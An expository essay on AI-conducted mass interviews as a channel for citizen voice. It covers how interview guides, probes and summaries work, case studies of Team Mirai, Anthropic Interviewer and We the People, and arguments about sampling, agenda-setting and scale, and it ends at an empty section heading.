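# AI-conducted mass interviews between passive sensing and citizen voice

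## What an AI-conducted mass interview is

In an AI mass interview, a language model questions many people separately and adapts its follow-up questions to each person's answers. The commissioner is the body that orders the interviews and receives the results, such as a government, party or company. A commissioner that holds public power over the people interviewed, as a city council does over its residents, is also a governor. Much of what is publicly known about the method comes from university researchers who wanted better opinion data and have published their costs and their instructions to the model.

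### How governments find out what people want

Governments already had several ways of learning what people want. One is passive sensing, which means inferring it from data people leave behind, such as posts, movements or purchases, without asking them. The Canton of Geneva's *What role should artificial intelligence play in democratic processes?* describes a government that follows a hashtag such as #mobility and uses software to pick out trends and complaints. The OECD's *Social Media Analytics for Water Sector Issues* (2026), an entry in a database of public AI projects, describes a water authority that used to spend four hours a day sorting posts on X by hand. Software now sorts them by sentiment, place and type of problem, and managers see the results on a dashboard. Passive sensing can also use data other than posts. Some American states, for example, plan roads with data from drivers'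 navigation apps.

The other ways involve words addressed to somebody. In a closed-question poll, researchers ask a sample of people the same questions with the same answer options. In an interview, the respondent answers freely and the interviewer can ask what an answer meant. Both begin when someone else decides to ask, whereas people start petitions, complaints and protests themselves. These are the clearest cases of articulated voice, which is what people say to those in power in their own words, on subjects and at times they choose. (This sense of "voice" comes from the economist Albert Hirschman.) Public consultations are a mixed case, since citizens write what they like but the government sets the subject and the closing date. They can also produce more text than a ministry can read. The French national consultation of 2019 drew 1.9 million submissions through its online platform,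 according to the OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*.

Some people think, with good reason, that passive sensing is enough. It is cheap and continuous, whereas elections and referendums are occasional. On these grounds, Meckel (2019), in *Let the data decide*, proposed that Switzerland use algorithms to evaluate its citizens' political preferences continuously, and called this an update to direct democracy rather than a break with it. Sensing can also include people who would never attend a hearing or answer a consultation. It records what people do, whereas people who know they are being asked may shade their answers. *Enabling the Digital Democratic Revival*, a 2024 research program for digital democracy, lists strategic calculation, concern for one's image and fear of punishment among the causes. If a commuter tells a pollster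 that she favors public transport but drives to work every day, both her answer and her driving are evidence, but the driving demands more of her. The objection that people shade their answers also applies to AI interviews, because they too ask people questions.

But the commuter's location data cannot show that the last bus leaves before her shift ends, that she would take a later bus if the stop had a light, or that she thinks the city should be worrying about rents instead. Reasons, conditions and objections to the question itself leave little trace in behavior. Posts sometimes contain them, but software that only reads posts cannot ask the writer to go on. In *Big Data and the Right to Political Participation* (2019), the legal scholar Saliternik objected that citizens mostly produce such data for other purposes, so their part in policymaking is passive, and that they have little control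 over how officials turn the data into "needs". People with less money and education also produce less data. *Enabling the Digital Democratic Revival* adds that people may not be aware of a preference until someone asks, so until then there is nothing to sense. As one remedy, Saliternik suggested developing AI that could analyze complex texts in bulk, so that governments could take in reasoned opinions as well as behavioral data.

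### One interview, step by step

*AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026) includes the full instructions for its interviews on German migration policy, so readers can follow an interview from beginning to end.

An AI-conducted mass interview starts with an invitation. On the platform that *AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026) describes, the organizer sends out a link or a QR code, which the respondent opens on a phone or computer without an appointment. Gallup, the polling company, has also tried AI interviewers that telephone people. Wuttke and colleagues told respondents at the outset that they would be talking to a language model, and asked them to agree that OpenAI and other outside firms could process their answers. People who ignore the link are missing from the results, so automation does not remove self-selection, the bias that arises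 when people decide for themselves whether to take part.

Before any respondent starts, the commissioner writes an interview guide that sets the interviewer's topics, core questions and manner. Human interviewers use such guides too, but here the model receives the guide as a prompt, a few pages of ordinary prose. The German guide gives the model the role of a competent interviewer for political science research and sets out how to open and close the conversation. A longer version adds rules of conduct, including a ten-minute limit and a ban on loaded wording. For example, the model may ask what someone thinks of the Skilled Worker Immigration Act, but may not add that the act is important for the economy. The questions start with a general opener, then cover the events that shaped the respondent's view, what a typical recent immigrant is like, how the parties have performed, which measures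 the country should adopt, and whether there is anything else to add about migration policy.

*Conversations at Scale* (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2025) describes the conversation as a simple loop. At every turn, the software sends the model the prompt and the whole conversation so far. The model returns its next question, the respondent answers, and the software adds both to the record. When the questions run out or the respondent wants to stop, the model returns a code that makes the software close the chat. To change the topic from housing choices to trust in government, Geiecke and Jaravel replaced only one paragraph of the prompt. The choice of model also affects the interview. When Wuttke and colleagues tried their prompt on GPT-5, then a new model, it asked too many follow-up questions and lost focus, so they went back to an older one.

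The opening question is deliberately broad. In the German study, it was "Quite generally, what do you think about immigration and migration policy in Germany?" Geiecke and Jaravel fix its wording so that every respondent starts with the same question.

From there the interviews diverge because of probes, which are follow-up questions that ask a respondent to explain or extend an answer. If someone calls migration "complicated", the model may ask what exactly they mean, for an example from daily life, how they experienced the migration debate of 2015, or why they think policy went the way it did. Under the longer German guide, the model is supposed to judge after each answer whether the respondent has answered fully and whether it has already probed enough. Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, capped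 the number of probes at three and forbade leading questions, though they acknowledge that the model sometimes ignored the cap. Gårdhus and colleagues control the interview more tightly. Their designers can have the main questions asked word for word, and separate calls to a model decide when the respondent has refused a question and when to move on.

Wuttke and colleagues instruct the model to put topics the respondent raises spontaneously ahead of the questionnaire. Geiecke and Jaravel instruct theirs not to discuss anything unrelated to the interview's purpose and to steer the conversation back. These rules are compatible because a respondent can have a great deal of freedom within a subject but almost none to change it.

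The next step is to code the interview transcript, which means sorting its passages into categories so that they can be counted. A language model usually does the first pass of this too. Austin and colleagues had one read the answers and propose a list of reasons people gave, then label the answers with items from that list. Wuttke and colleagues drew up their own categories and had trained researchers check the model's labels.

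A person or program then summarizes the interviews, and most officials will see only the summary. The British government already uses software to summarize responses to written consultations. According to its page *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, manual analysis takes months and costs up to £100,000 per consultation, while a software tool does the work in hours and displays the results on dashboards. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) warns that an AI interviewer may produce summaries that leave out relevant details.

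The last step is the decision, which the software does not control. A commissioner can read the summary and do nothing. Citizens seem to expect this of older forms of consultation. In the OECD's 2023 survey on trust, fewer than one in three thought their government would adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation.

Most of the dispute about the method concerns three of these steps: choosing the questions, choosing the moment and writing the summary. Respondents ordinarily have no part in any of them. The German guide lets people name any measure they want in migration policy, but it has no question about whether migration deserves the attention. Geiecke and Jaravel interviewed French voters a week before the 2024 legislative election, when the answers could still have an effect, but a government could just as easily ask the week after a law has passed. The summary is the hardest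 of the three for respondents to check. Geiecke and Jaravel ask each person to grade, from 1 to 4, how well the interview captured their views, but respondents are grading only their own conversation, before anyone has summarized the others.

### Depth and scale

Social researchers have long wanted something like this. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld wrote in 1944 that students of society had always tried to combine the value of detailed qualitative work with techniques they could manage on a mass basis. They mostly had to choose between the two.

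Polls can reach samples large enough for researchers to compare one group with another. Fixed wording makes answers comparable and, as *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2026) points out, limits the influence of individual interviewers. But a poll can only measure what its designers thought of in advance. Wuttke and colleagues imagine three people who give the same anti-immigration answer on a scale. One has just had trouble finding an apartment. Another speaks warmly of immigrant colleagues and draws his own distinction between "sustainable" and "excessive" immigration. The third is repeating a family norm and has few thoughts of her own. Building more housing might satisfy the first and make no difference to the third, but a government could not learn this from the poll.

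An interview would bring out the difference, but each one takes a skilled person's time. Conducting a thousand interviews takes roughly a thousand times the labor of one, and transcribing and reading them takes more, so interview studies stayed small.

Language models loosen this constraint because they can follow one interview guide in any number of conversations at once. Geiecke and Jaravel report that their platform can conduct thousands of interviews within hours. Austin and colleagues calculated a direct cost of about $0.008 per interview, or $10.44 for all the interviews in their study. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o prices from March 7, 2025, and assumed a very inefficient setup. They paid each participant far more, $3.

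That figure covers the model's processing of fairly short exchanges and leaves out the work of writing and testing a guide. Commercial prices are separate. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) puts an AI-moderated interview at about 20% of the cost of a human-moderated one. Even so, the scarce resource is now respondents' time rather than interviewers, and perhaps also the attention of the officials who are supposed to take notice.

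It is less settled whether AI interviews keep the depth of human ones. In *Can AI interview?*, Rogers and Carlsen (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text chat with either an AI interviewer or a trained but non-expert human one. The interviews lasted about equally long, but the AI asked more than twice as many questions and elicited roughly 65% more text per interview. Answers to individual questions tended to be longer with the human interviewers, though this difference was no longer significant after statistical correction. Only students in the AI group skipped questions. The sample was too small to rule out moderate differences in quality, and the AI was a small model run on local machines, so the result probably understates what larger models can do. Still, a short typed chat has less depth than the long conversations qualitative researchers have with people they have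 come to know.

An AI-conducted mass interview could let a governor hear reasons and conditions that sensing misses, from far more people than interviewers could reach before, at a price that is very small relative to a public budget. Respondents would speak in their own words, as articulated voice requires. But articulated voice also requires that they choose the subject and the time, and in the procedure above the commissioner chooses both. Agenda-setting, or deciding which questions come up for discussion or decision at all, is a form of power separate from the power to answer them. Does an AI mass interview elicit articulated voice, or does agenda-setting stay with the governor?

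## Who has interviewed the public with AI so far

Three large projects outside universities have used AI to find out what the public thinks. Team Mirai, a young Japanese political party, interviews voters about bills and policies. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, interviewed more than 80,000 of its users in one week. In the United States, Google's technology incubator Jigsaw and the Napolitan Institute, a public-opinion organization, held a national conversation called We the People, which seems to have been closer to a focus group than an interview. None of these organizations governs the people it questioned, although Team Mirai has seats in the Diet, Japan's national legislature.

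### Team Mirai

Takahiro Anno, a software engineer and science-fiction writer, ran for governor of Tokyo as an independent in 2024 and finished fifth of 56 candidates. He founded the party Team Mirai in May 2025 and won an upper house seat that July. The party won eleven lower house seats in February 2026. In *Rewiring Democracy Now*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) talked to Anno and two colleagues about what their software is for. Anno named three problems: how to involve many people in policymaking, how to get more than a shallow opinion from each of them, and how to extract something usable from the result.

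The party has built many tools, and their numbers are easy to mix up. During the Tokyo campaign, an AI avatar of Anno answered 8,600 questions from voters on a seventeen-day livestream. Before the 2026 election, an app that explains the party's manifesto received more than 38,000 questions and 6,000 suggestions, according to *Japan's Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It*. Another chatbot, Idobata, turns people's remarks into proposed amendments to the manifesto, and produced 98% of the roughly 9,700 suggestions for one version of it. Voters decide what to bring up with all of these tools, at least within the range of the manifesto, so the tools are closer to articulated voice than an interview like Mirai AI Interview, in which the AI questions the voter.

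Team Mirai sets the interviewer up for one topic at a time, then posts an invitation with a link on platforms such as X. The party therefore chooses the subject and the timing, and it hears from people who come across the link and want to answer. Anno told Schneier and Sanders that he knows these people may be unrepresentative of the population. He uses the interviews to learn the range of views, not to count votes. That seems sensible, since an objection can be worth knowing about however few people share it. But with such a sample, even thousands of interviews can't reliably measure how common an opinion is.

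By December 7, 2025, the interviewer's dashboard showed more than 8,200 interviews on about fifteen topics, totaling about 5,000 hours. Nearly a third of that time was spent on a single bill to reduce the size of the Diet. By early 2026 the total had reached about 8,000 hours.

The recorded hours probably overstate how much people said. They imply an average of about 37 minutes per interview, but Schneier and Sanders found that most conversations were short. The consultation on the Diet bill produced just over 36,000 messages, counting both sides, or about one every three minutes if the messages and hours cover the same period. Schneier and Sanders describe one forty-minute session in which the respondent answered about two dozen times, so messages from both sides came at roughly three times the average pace. Much of the recorded time may come from chats that people left open.

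That session, from October 18, illustrates how the AI asks questions. It first asked whether the respondent agreed that the Diet should shrink, then why a smaller Diet would match the popular will better, and then what the respondent would think if the cut applied to the seats filled by proportional representation rather than to the total. Later the respondent resisted this line of questioning and made a different point. A neutral interviewer could well have asked about proportional representation too, so the question isn't evidence of slant. But Team Mirai had a stake in the answer, because Anno had won his seat by proportional representation, as the party's lower-house members later did.

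An AI-generated summary condensed the 36,000 messages into thirteen main findings, with dozens of citations to individual responses. Team Mirai also publishes each session in anonymized form. Anyone can therefore check the findings against the conversations, which is impossible when a commissioner publishes only the summary.

In October 2026 Anno himself wrote that Team Mirai had opened up how it collects opinions, through AI interviews and similar tools, and how it announces its decisions, but had left the process in between a "black box". The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *チームみらいが党の目標「OKR」を公開* ("Team Mirai publishes its goals"), lists what the party promised to open next, including videos of the internal meetings where it decides how to vote on bills.

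The party has meanwhile moved its consultations closer to the Diet's daily work. In October 2025 it released Mirai Gikai ("Mirai Assembly"), an app where every bill under discussion has a page with a plain summary and a chatbot that answers questions about it. The app drew 440,000 views in its first two days. At first it mostly informed people, but by August 2026 they could also use it to submit opinions on bills. In *일본 정당 팀미라이 대표 안노 타카히로*, an email interview with 조 (2026) for HuffPost Korea, Anno said that the party had based questions in the Diet on some of these opinions. He did not say whether an AI interviewer draws the opinions out or people write them down themselves.

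He did say that one person could submit several opinions, and that the party intended to connect the app to My Number, Japan's national identification system. This would make it harder for a few people to pose as many, but it might also deter people who don't want to identify themselves to a political party before criticizing a bill.

The targets that Team Mirai set itself for the last quarter of 2026 provide firmer evidence about AI interviews. Each of its twelve legislators' offices is supposed to get something specific and new from the government, such as a minister's commitment in an answer. According to 日本時事新聞, an office may count this as a success only if it has recorded which part of its questioning corresponds to which AI interview. As of October 30, the party had not yet judged any office by this standard. It also wanted to collect and publish 10,000 statements from citizens by the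 end of December and had reached 2,741. The party also used AI interviews to hear opinions on a change in its own direction, which it completed in October.

Other parties have adopted some of Team Mirai's software, which is free for anyone to use. Anno said in early 2026 that the Liberal Democratic Party, the dominant governing party, had agreed to use the Gikai app, which explains bills, and Marumie, which shows how politicians spend money. The Democratic Party for the People has launched its own version of the Action Board, which awards volunteers points for putting up posters or sharing posts. The AI interviewer was not mentioned in either case. If the Liberal Democrats adopted it too, a governing party would be interviewing the public with AI software built by a much smaller rival.

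### Anthropic Interviewer

Anthropic asked people about AI itself, a subject in which it has a stake. It first tried its tool on 1,250 working people recruited through crowdworking platforms (Anthropic, 2025, *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer*). Of these, 1,000 came from the general workforce, 125 came from creative professions and 125 were scientists. Anthropic added the two smaller groups because the role of AI in their work is disputed and changing fast.

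The model wrote the first draft of the interview guide. Anthropic's staff gave it the research goals, advice on good interviewing and their own hypotheses about each group, and it generated questions and a plan for the conversation, which researchers then edited. This saves work, but an AI interviewer given the researchers' hypotheses may, like a human interviewer, keep probing until someone confirms them. The interviews took place in writing and lasted 10 to 15 minutes. A researcher and the model then searched the transcripts together for answers to the research questions, while a separate AI tool grouped the material by theme and counted how often each theme came up.

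In the general workforce, 86% said in an accompanying survey that AI saved them time. In the interviews, 69% mentioned a social stigma around using AI at work, and 55% expressed anxiety about what AI would do to their future. Of the scientists, 91% wanted more help from AI in their research, but in 79% of their interviews the main obstacle was a lack of trust in it.

The first test also allows a rare comparison between asking people and sensing what they do. According to the interviews, 65% of participants mainly used AI to work alongside them, and 35% mainly handed tasks over to it. Anthropic's analysis of actual conversations with Claude had found a more even split, with 47% of tasks in the first category and 49% in the second. The difference may arise because people like to describe themselves as more in charge than they are, or because the two figures come from different groups, whose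 members may also use other companies' products. Someone who appears in the logs to hand over a whole task may also rewrite the result after closing the chat, which the logs cannot capture and an interviewer can learn only from the respondent's own account.

For one week in December 2025, Anthropic used a pop-up in Claude.ai to invite people with free or paid personal accounts to take an interview, provided they had signed up at least two weeks earlier. 80,508 people from 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. The invitation could hardly reach people who had never used AI, or who had tried Claude and given it up. Participation was also geographically uneven. According to the rounded regional figures in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026), nearly half of the respondents lived in North America or Western Europe, and only about 2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa.

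The AI interviewer asked everyone the same core questions, including "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" and "Has AI ever taken a step towards that vision for you?" It then asked whether AI could develop in ways contrary to that vision or to what the respondent valued. Between these questions, it adapted its follow-ups to the respondent's answers.

The follow-ups affected the results. Many people began by talking about productivity, and the interviewer asked what being more productive would make possible for them. A wish to automate email, for example, then turned out to be a wish for more time with family. Because Anthropic assigned each respondent to a single main category of wish, a follow-up could change someone's category. A questionnaire that stopped at the first answer would presumably have found more people who wanted efficiency and fewer who wanted time with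 family. The second answer isn't necessarily truer, since few people who are asked what lies behind their wish for efficiency will say that nothing does.

Claude also coded the conversations, sorting each by the respondent's main wish, worries, experience with AI and general attitude to it. It allowed one main wish per person but any number of worries. It also picked out representative quotations. A small team of researchers analyzed the responses after identifying details were removed, and people checked the quotations again before publication.

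The largest group, 18.8%, wanted AI to take over routine work so they could focus on more demanding tasks. The next largest groups wanted personal growth or wellbeing (13.7%), help with organizing everyday life (13.5%) and more free time (11.1%). Most (81%) said AI had already taken a step toward what they wanted. The most common worry was that AI is unreliable (26.7%), followed by jobs and the economy (22.3%) and the loss of human autonomy (21.9%). About 11% expressed no concern. The model rated 67% as positive about AI overall, with more optimism in South America, Africa and much of Asia than in Europe or the United States. These percentages cover only Claude users who chose to be interviewed and can't be generalized to the public.

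Anthropic could also separate what people had experienced from what they expected. A third of respondents talked about AI's benefits for learning, and 91% of them said they had benefited this way themselves. Seventeen percent worried that AI would weaken people's ability to think, and 46% of them had seen it happen. Hopes and fears also tended to occur in the same person. People who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it.

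The interview guide may have produced part of this last pattern, since it asked people first for a hope and then for something that would go against it. Anthropic acknowledges this problem but argues that the order of the questions should have affected every topic equally, whereas the link between a hope and the corresponding fear was much stronger for some topics than for others. This is a reasonable argument that the guide didn't cause the differences between topics, but it doesn't establish how much of the overall link the guide created.

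Anthropic released all the transcripts from its first test, with the participants' consent. From the December study, it published its analysis and a searchable collection of quotations. Its data policy for the interviewer allows it to store interviews for up to five years and to use them for research and to improve its models and services. Individual responses carry no user ID when product or research staff read them. A separate safety team may review an interview if software flags it for breaking the company's usage rules.

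Storing interviews matters because a commissioner can return to them with new questions. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (April 2026) drew on the same conversations to study jobs and productivity. It found that respondents worry more about losing their work to AI if that work is more exposed to AI or if they are early in their careers. The topic was close to what respondents had talked about, and Anthropic had told them it would use their answers for research, but nobody interviewed them again. When interviews are reused this way, the archive starts to resemble the material of passive sensing.

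Anthropic believes the December study is the largest and most multilingual qualitative study ever. The largest earlier studies it found were the World Bank's "Voices of the Poor" project and the genocide testimonies in the USC Shoah Foundation's archive, with about 60,000 participants each. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* calls the claim plausible. That is probably fair for the number of participants, but a short typed chat about AI has little in common with a genocide survivor's testimony.

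### We the People

Jigsaw and the Napolitan Institute planned We the People as a series of conversations about the nation's founding ideals, its most urgent issues and its future. The series was timed to end in a joint declaration for the 250th anniversary of American independence in July 2026. The first conversation was about freedom and equality. The organizers published its results in November 2025 and announced another, on American values, for early 2026.

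They also had more control over who took part than the other two commissioners did. The Napolitan Institute (2025) reports that the first conversation brought together five people from every congressional district, more than 2,400 in all. (Five from each of the 435 districts would make only 2,175, so some places must have supplied more. Jigsaw puts participation in the series at over 2,500.) No region could dominate because more of its residents clicked on a link, as could happen with Team Mirai's interviews. District quotas cannot remove self-selection altogether, though. Participants spent more than an hour each on average, and people willing to discuss freedom and equality for that long may differ from their neighbors.

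It is less clear what the AI did while people were talking. According to Jigsaw's *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI*, participants expressed their beliefs in their own words, responded to one another's ideas and voted on propositions that AI had generated from everybody's contributions. AI also helped to analyze and condense the views for the published report. Neither Jigsaw's nor the Napolitan Institute's announcement of the project mentions an AI that read people's answers and asked them to explain. An AI may have done so, but the procedure they describe would work just as well if people typed answers to set prompts and the AI processed those answers afterwards.

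The amount of text is also inconclusive. The conversation took 2,700 participant hours and generated over 1.6 million words, or somewhat under 700 words per person. That is not much for an hour, so participants presumably spent much of their time reading and voting on what others had written.

Without probes, We the People falls outside the definition of an AI mass interview. Even with them it would be a hybrid, because participants also reacted to each other. But the format gave participants an influence that the other two projects did not, because everyone voted on propositions based on what they wrote. The AI chose the wording and the organizers chose the theme, but within that theme a participant could propose an idea the organizers had not thought of and see how other people voted on it.

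The results appeared as an interactive public report. The Napolitan Institute points out that the report includes the small minority who rejected freedom and equality as founding ideals. Both organizers also asked participants whether they felt represented, and most said they did.

### Neither ministries nor city halls

A political party, a company and a civic partnership have run all the large deployments publicly documented so far. The British government's consultation software does not put questions to people. The university studies in Germany and France dealt with public policy, but the researchers had no power to change it.

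This limits what anyone can conclude about governors. The three projects show that large numbers of people will answer questions through such systems and that one organization can handle the conversations in dozens of languages, but not how people answer when the interviewer works for the tax office or the agency that pays their benefits. Claude users have little to fear from Anthropic if they complain about Claude, and they can switch to a competitor. Residents may be more guarded about criticizing the police to an interviewer acting for the city. People might also answer more carefully if the commissioner could act directly on what they said.

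Team Mirai's incentives also differ from a ministry's. Team Mirai can put an awkward finding from its interviews to a minister and gain credit for it. A ministry that ran the same interviews would be collecting awkward findings about itself and deciding whether to publish them. Of the three commissioners, Team Mirai is still the closest to a government because its legislators vote on some of the bills it asks about, although its twelve Diet members can question the government without being able to run it.

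| | Team Mirai | Anthropic, first test | Anthropic, December 2025 | We the People, first conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Commissioner** | Political party | AI company | AI company | Google's Jigsaw and the Napolitan Institute |
| **Topics and timing** | Party chooses both; many topics are current bills or policies | Company chooses; AI at work | Company chooses; hopes and fears about AI, one week | Organizers choose; freedom and equality, ahead of the 250th anniversary |
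| **Who could take part** | People who come across the party's link | Recruits from crowdworking platforms | Personal Claude accounts at least two weeks old | At least five people per congressional district |
| **Scale** | Over 8,200 interviews by December 7, 2025 | 1,250 interviews | 80,508 interviews | Over 2,400 participants |
| **AI follow-up questions** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned by the organizers |
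| **Summary** | AI findings with citations to individual sessions | Researchers and AI | AI coding, analysis by researchers | AI-generated propositions, votes and AI-assisted report |
| **Published** | Anonymous sessions and summary | All transcripts and analysis | Analysis and selected quotations | Interactive report |

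## The case that AI interviews give people a voice

The case that AI interviews give people a voice rests more on argument than on results, because there has been no large government deployment. Part of the case predates language models and began as a defense of opinion polls. It consists of four claims: people can say things that no questionnaire foresaw, asking people reaches those who would otherwise stay silent, software lets officials take in far more than they could read, and explaining a view helps people form one. Each could be true even if the others were false.

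### Answers nobody wrote in advance

Wuttke and colleagues argue that closed-question polls suffer from the "streetlight problem". It is named after an old joke about a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there, although he dropped them elsewhere. Researchers who write the answer options in advance can likewise find only the opinions they expected, however many questions they ask.

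Adding poll questions would capture the views of only some of the three imagined opponents of immigration. After hearing about the search for an apartment, a researcher could ask about housing in the next poll. But the man who distinguishes "sustainable" from "excessive" immigration invented that distinction, so nobody could have listed it as an option before he said it.

Answer options can also put ideas into people's heads. Someone who has never connected immigration with crime may do so once a poll offers crime as a reason, and the researchers record a concern that their question created. If an interview opens with a broad question, researchers can see what a person mentions first and what comes up only after a prompt.

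All this assumes that people have thoughts of their own on the subject and that the interviewer's probes don't supply them. Migration is a favorable case because most Germans have heard a lot about it. Wuttke and colleagues compared their interviews with all the migration questions in the German Longitudinal Election Study and found considerations that the questions had missed. They leave open whether interviews would be as rich on subjects that are technical or that few people follow, which make up much of what a city council decides. If coded interviews about parking rules or sewer charges added little to what a good questionnaire covers, the streetlight argument would fail for much of government.

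### Hearing people who do not speak up

Defenders of opinion polls have long argued that asking everyone offsets the louder voices of organized groups. The political scientist V. O. Key wrote in 1942 that polls could deflate pressure groups' claims about public sentiment, according to the Scholars Strategy Network, an association of researchers. Sidney Verba (1996) made a case based on equality in *The Citizen as Respondent*, a presidential address to the American Political Science Association. He started from the premise that elected officials should give equal consideration to the needs and preferences of all citizens, which requires equal information about everyone. Citizens supply much of this information themselves, by writing letters, giving money, protesting and working in campaigns. But these activities take money, time and skill, which people have in very unequal amounts. Officials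 therefore learn more about what well-off and educated people want, even if they try to be fair.

Verba's data came mostly from a large American survey of political activity. About 90% of people with advanced education and professional jobs said they planned meetings and gave presentations, compared with about 5% of people with a high-school education and lower-status jobs. Voters were fairly representative of the public, but officials learn little from a vote beyond the choice of a candidate. People who took part in ways that gave officials more information were less representative.

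In a poll, by contrast, researchers pick people at random and call again when nobody answers. Respondents need no money, little skill and no interest in politics.

Verba accepted that people who stay silent sometimes simply care less, and gave abortion as an example. Twice as many respondents took the most pro-choice position as the most pro-life one, and the pro-choice group were three times as likely to have a college education. Yet abortion was the subject of 58% of the pro-life group's political activity and only 11% of the pro-choice group's. Verba thought such an intense minority deserved extra weight, though officials would still learn from a poll that it was a minority.

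Welfare recipients were silent for a different reason. They had more cause to speak up than Social Security recipients but were less able to. People on Aid to Families with Dependent Children, then a cash welfare program for poor families, were more than twice as likely as people on Social Security to report serious trouble meeting basic needs for food, housing or health care. But three times as many Social Security recipients had been politically active about their program, and they were eight times as likely to belong to an organization concerned with it.

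In *The Future of Constituent Engagement*, Neblo (2025) told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that probably only one in seven Americans contacts their representative in a given year, and that people with college degrees are more likely to do so. Of those in his survey who had not made contact, more than 40% believed that members did not care about their concerns, and more than 47% found making contact too difficult or time-consuming.

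Verba thought polls were an inadequate remedy. He said closed questions provide "low-grade information" and give silent people a voice that is neither strong nor clear. An AI interview could improve on this by letting a randomly selected welfare recipient explain which need went unmet and what happened when she applied for help. Verba also pointed out that people know their own circumstances better than anyone else does. His argument may therefore support interviews even more strongly than it supports polls, although his worry that the surveyor chooses the topic applies to both.

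The obvious objection is that Verba's equality comes from representative samples, which open invitations do not produce. Verba dismissed polls that readers clip out of magazines and mail in, because the respondents select themselves. Respondents to Team Mirai's links and Anthropic's pop-up also select themselves. Jigsaw calls the participants in We the People "a microcosm of the nation", but Verba also rejected quota sampling, in which recruiters can fill each quota with whoever is easiest to find.

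This is a decisive objection to any claim that the existing deployments give everyone an equal voice. AI interviews might still do so, because a commissioner can send the link to a random sample of residents instead of posting it. An open link might also reach a broader group than a public hearing does, but that needs checking in each case, because people who answer political chatbots may be younger than people who attend hearings without being more representative.

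Random invitations would still leave two problems. The first is that people can decline. By the time Verba spoke, refusal rates in leading American academic surveys had risen from under 10% to between 25% and 30%, and a conversation asks more of people than ticking boxes. Of the eight ways of engaging with Congress in Neblo's survey, an AI chatbot on a member's website was the only one that most respondents did not say they were likely to use. (He asked about chatbots in general, so people might feel differently about an interview.)

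The other problem is that an interview draws on the skills whose unequal distribution worried Verba. A professor's tick counts as much as a cleaner's in a poll, but in an interview the professor will probably write more, give clearer reasons and supply the sentence that officials quote. Analysts could reduce this advantage by counting people rather than passages, and commissioners could let people speak instead of type.

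Verba's argument supports AI interviews only if the people who finish them after a random invitation are less well-off and less educated than those who already write to their representatives. It also depends on active and inactive citizens wanting different things. Some studies had found that voters and nonvoters differ little in their policy preferences. Verba replied that the gaps are much larger for other kinds of participation, and when researchers compare people's needs and the issues that move them to act rather than their answers to set questions.

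### More than officials can read

Even if everyone spoke up, officials could not read or hear everything people said. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders think AI can change this. In Democracy Works' *How AI is changing democracy* (2026), Schneier describes democracy as an information system that turns individual preferences into group decisions. On this view, information is lost when nobody reads a person's letter, even if the person benefited from writing it.

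They had already made this argument about written comments in *AI could shore up democracy* (The Conversation, 2023). They wrote that up to 90% of what constituents send to legislators consists of mass emails organized by advocacy groups, which staff largely ignore. AI could summarize the messages into a few common themes, which is practical but loses personal stories and unusual arguments. It could also find messages with arguments that appear nowhere else and show them to a legislator. Without such a tool, officials would keep choosing whom to hear by criteria such as who donated the most or who employs their former staff.

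AI can also interview people, as well as read what they have written. In *Japan’s Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It*, Schneier and Sanders call the party's AI interviewer "a deliberative reasoning process that scales". Sanders also values how Team Mirai's software turns conversations into proposed edits to the party's platform, because people can then see whether what they said had any effect.

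Yasmin Green, the head of Jigsaw, began by asking why people don't take part. In TechStuff's *Big Tech, Small Town w/ Yasmin Green* (2025), she describes a project in Bowling Green, Kentucky, a city that expects to grow very quickly. Her team first spent time with elderly people, students, recent migrants and people who had just left prison. These people thought they lacked the expertise, they did not matter or nobody would listen. One student said he couldn't go to a planning meeting because he wasn't a lawyer, but when he went, he found no lawyers there.

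The county's leader had told the team that public meetings drew eight or nine people. About 8,000 people took part online over a month, answering a single question about what they wanted for Bowling Green's future and voting on each other's answers. According to Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age*, they contributed 3,940 ideas. AI sorted these into themes, with links back to the residents' own words. Green says officials had earlier asked for views on a riverside development and heard from only a few people, who opposed it. Online, more than 75% supported it.

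This project shows that many people will write to local leaders if it is easy, and that software can organize the results. It was not an AI mass interview, because no AI asked follow-up questions, and Green says it was not meant to be thousands of one-on-one conversations. The sampling objection also applies, since the 75% may partly reflect who chose to take part.

Green also claims that people feel heard. She told Albergotti (2025), in *Jigsaw CEO Yasmin Green on the power of AI in polling*, that the share of participants who said they felt heard by their fellow Americans rose from 40% before We the People to 68% after an hour. Albergotti describes the method as polling with an AI chatbot, which sounds more like an interview than the organizers' own announcements do. Green calls feeling heard a human need, and she may well be right. But the participants felt heard by each other, not by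 anyone in power, and people can feel heard by a government that then ignores them.

The argument from scale assumes that officials fail to listen because they lack the means. In *How AI Can Unlock Public Wisdom and Revitalize Democratic Governance*, Sarabi (2025) explicitly argues that institutions have often left long answers unused because they had too little time, expertise or technology to deal with them. In Fort Collins, Colorado, AI helped the city analyze more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land. The analysis informed the city council and a civic assembly, which agreed on 22 recommendations.

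Neblo thinks the problem starts earlier, with how citizens and officials regard each other. About 35% of the people in his survey who had not contacted their representatives thought the representatives would not change their minds anyway. He wants AI to free staff time for real exchanges with constituents, not to replace those exchanges. If he is right, offices that receive excellent summaries of thousands of interviews will decide much as they did before, and evidence of this would defeat the argument from scale. The Fort Collins case suggests that capacity does matter, at least where a council already wants advice.

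### Working out what one thinks

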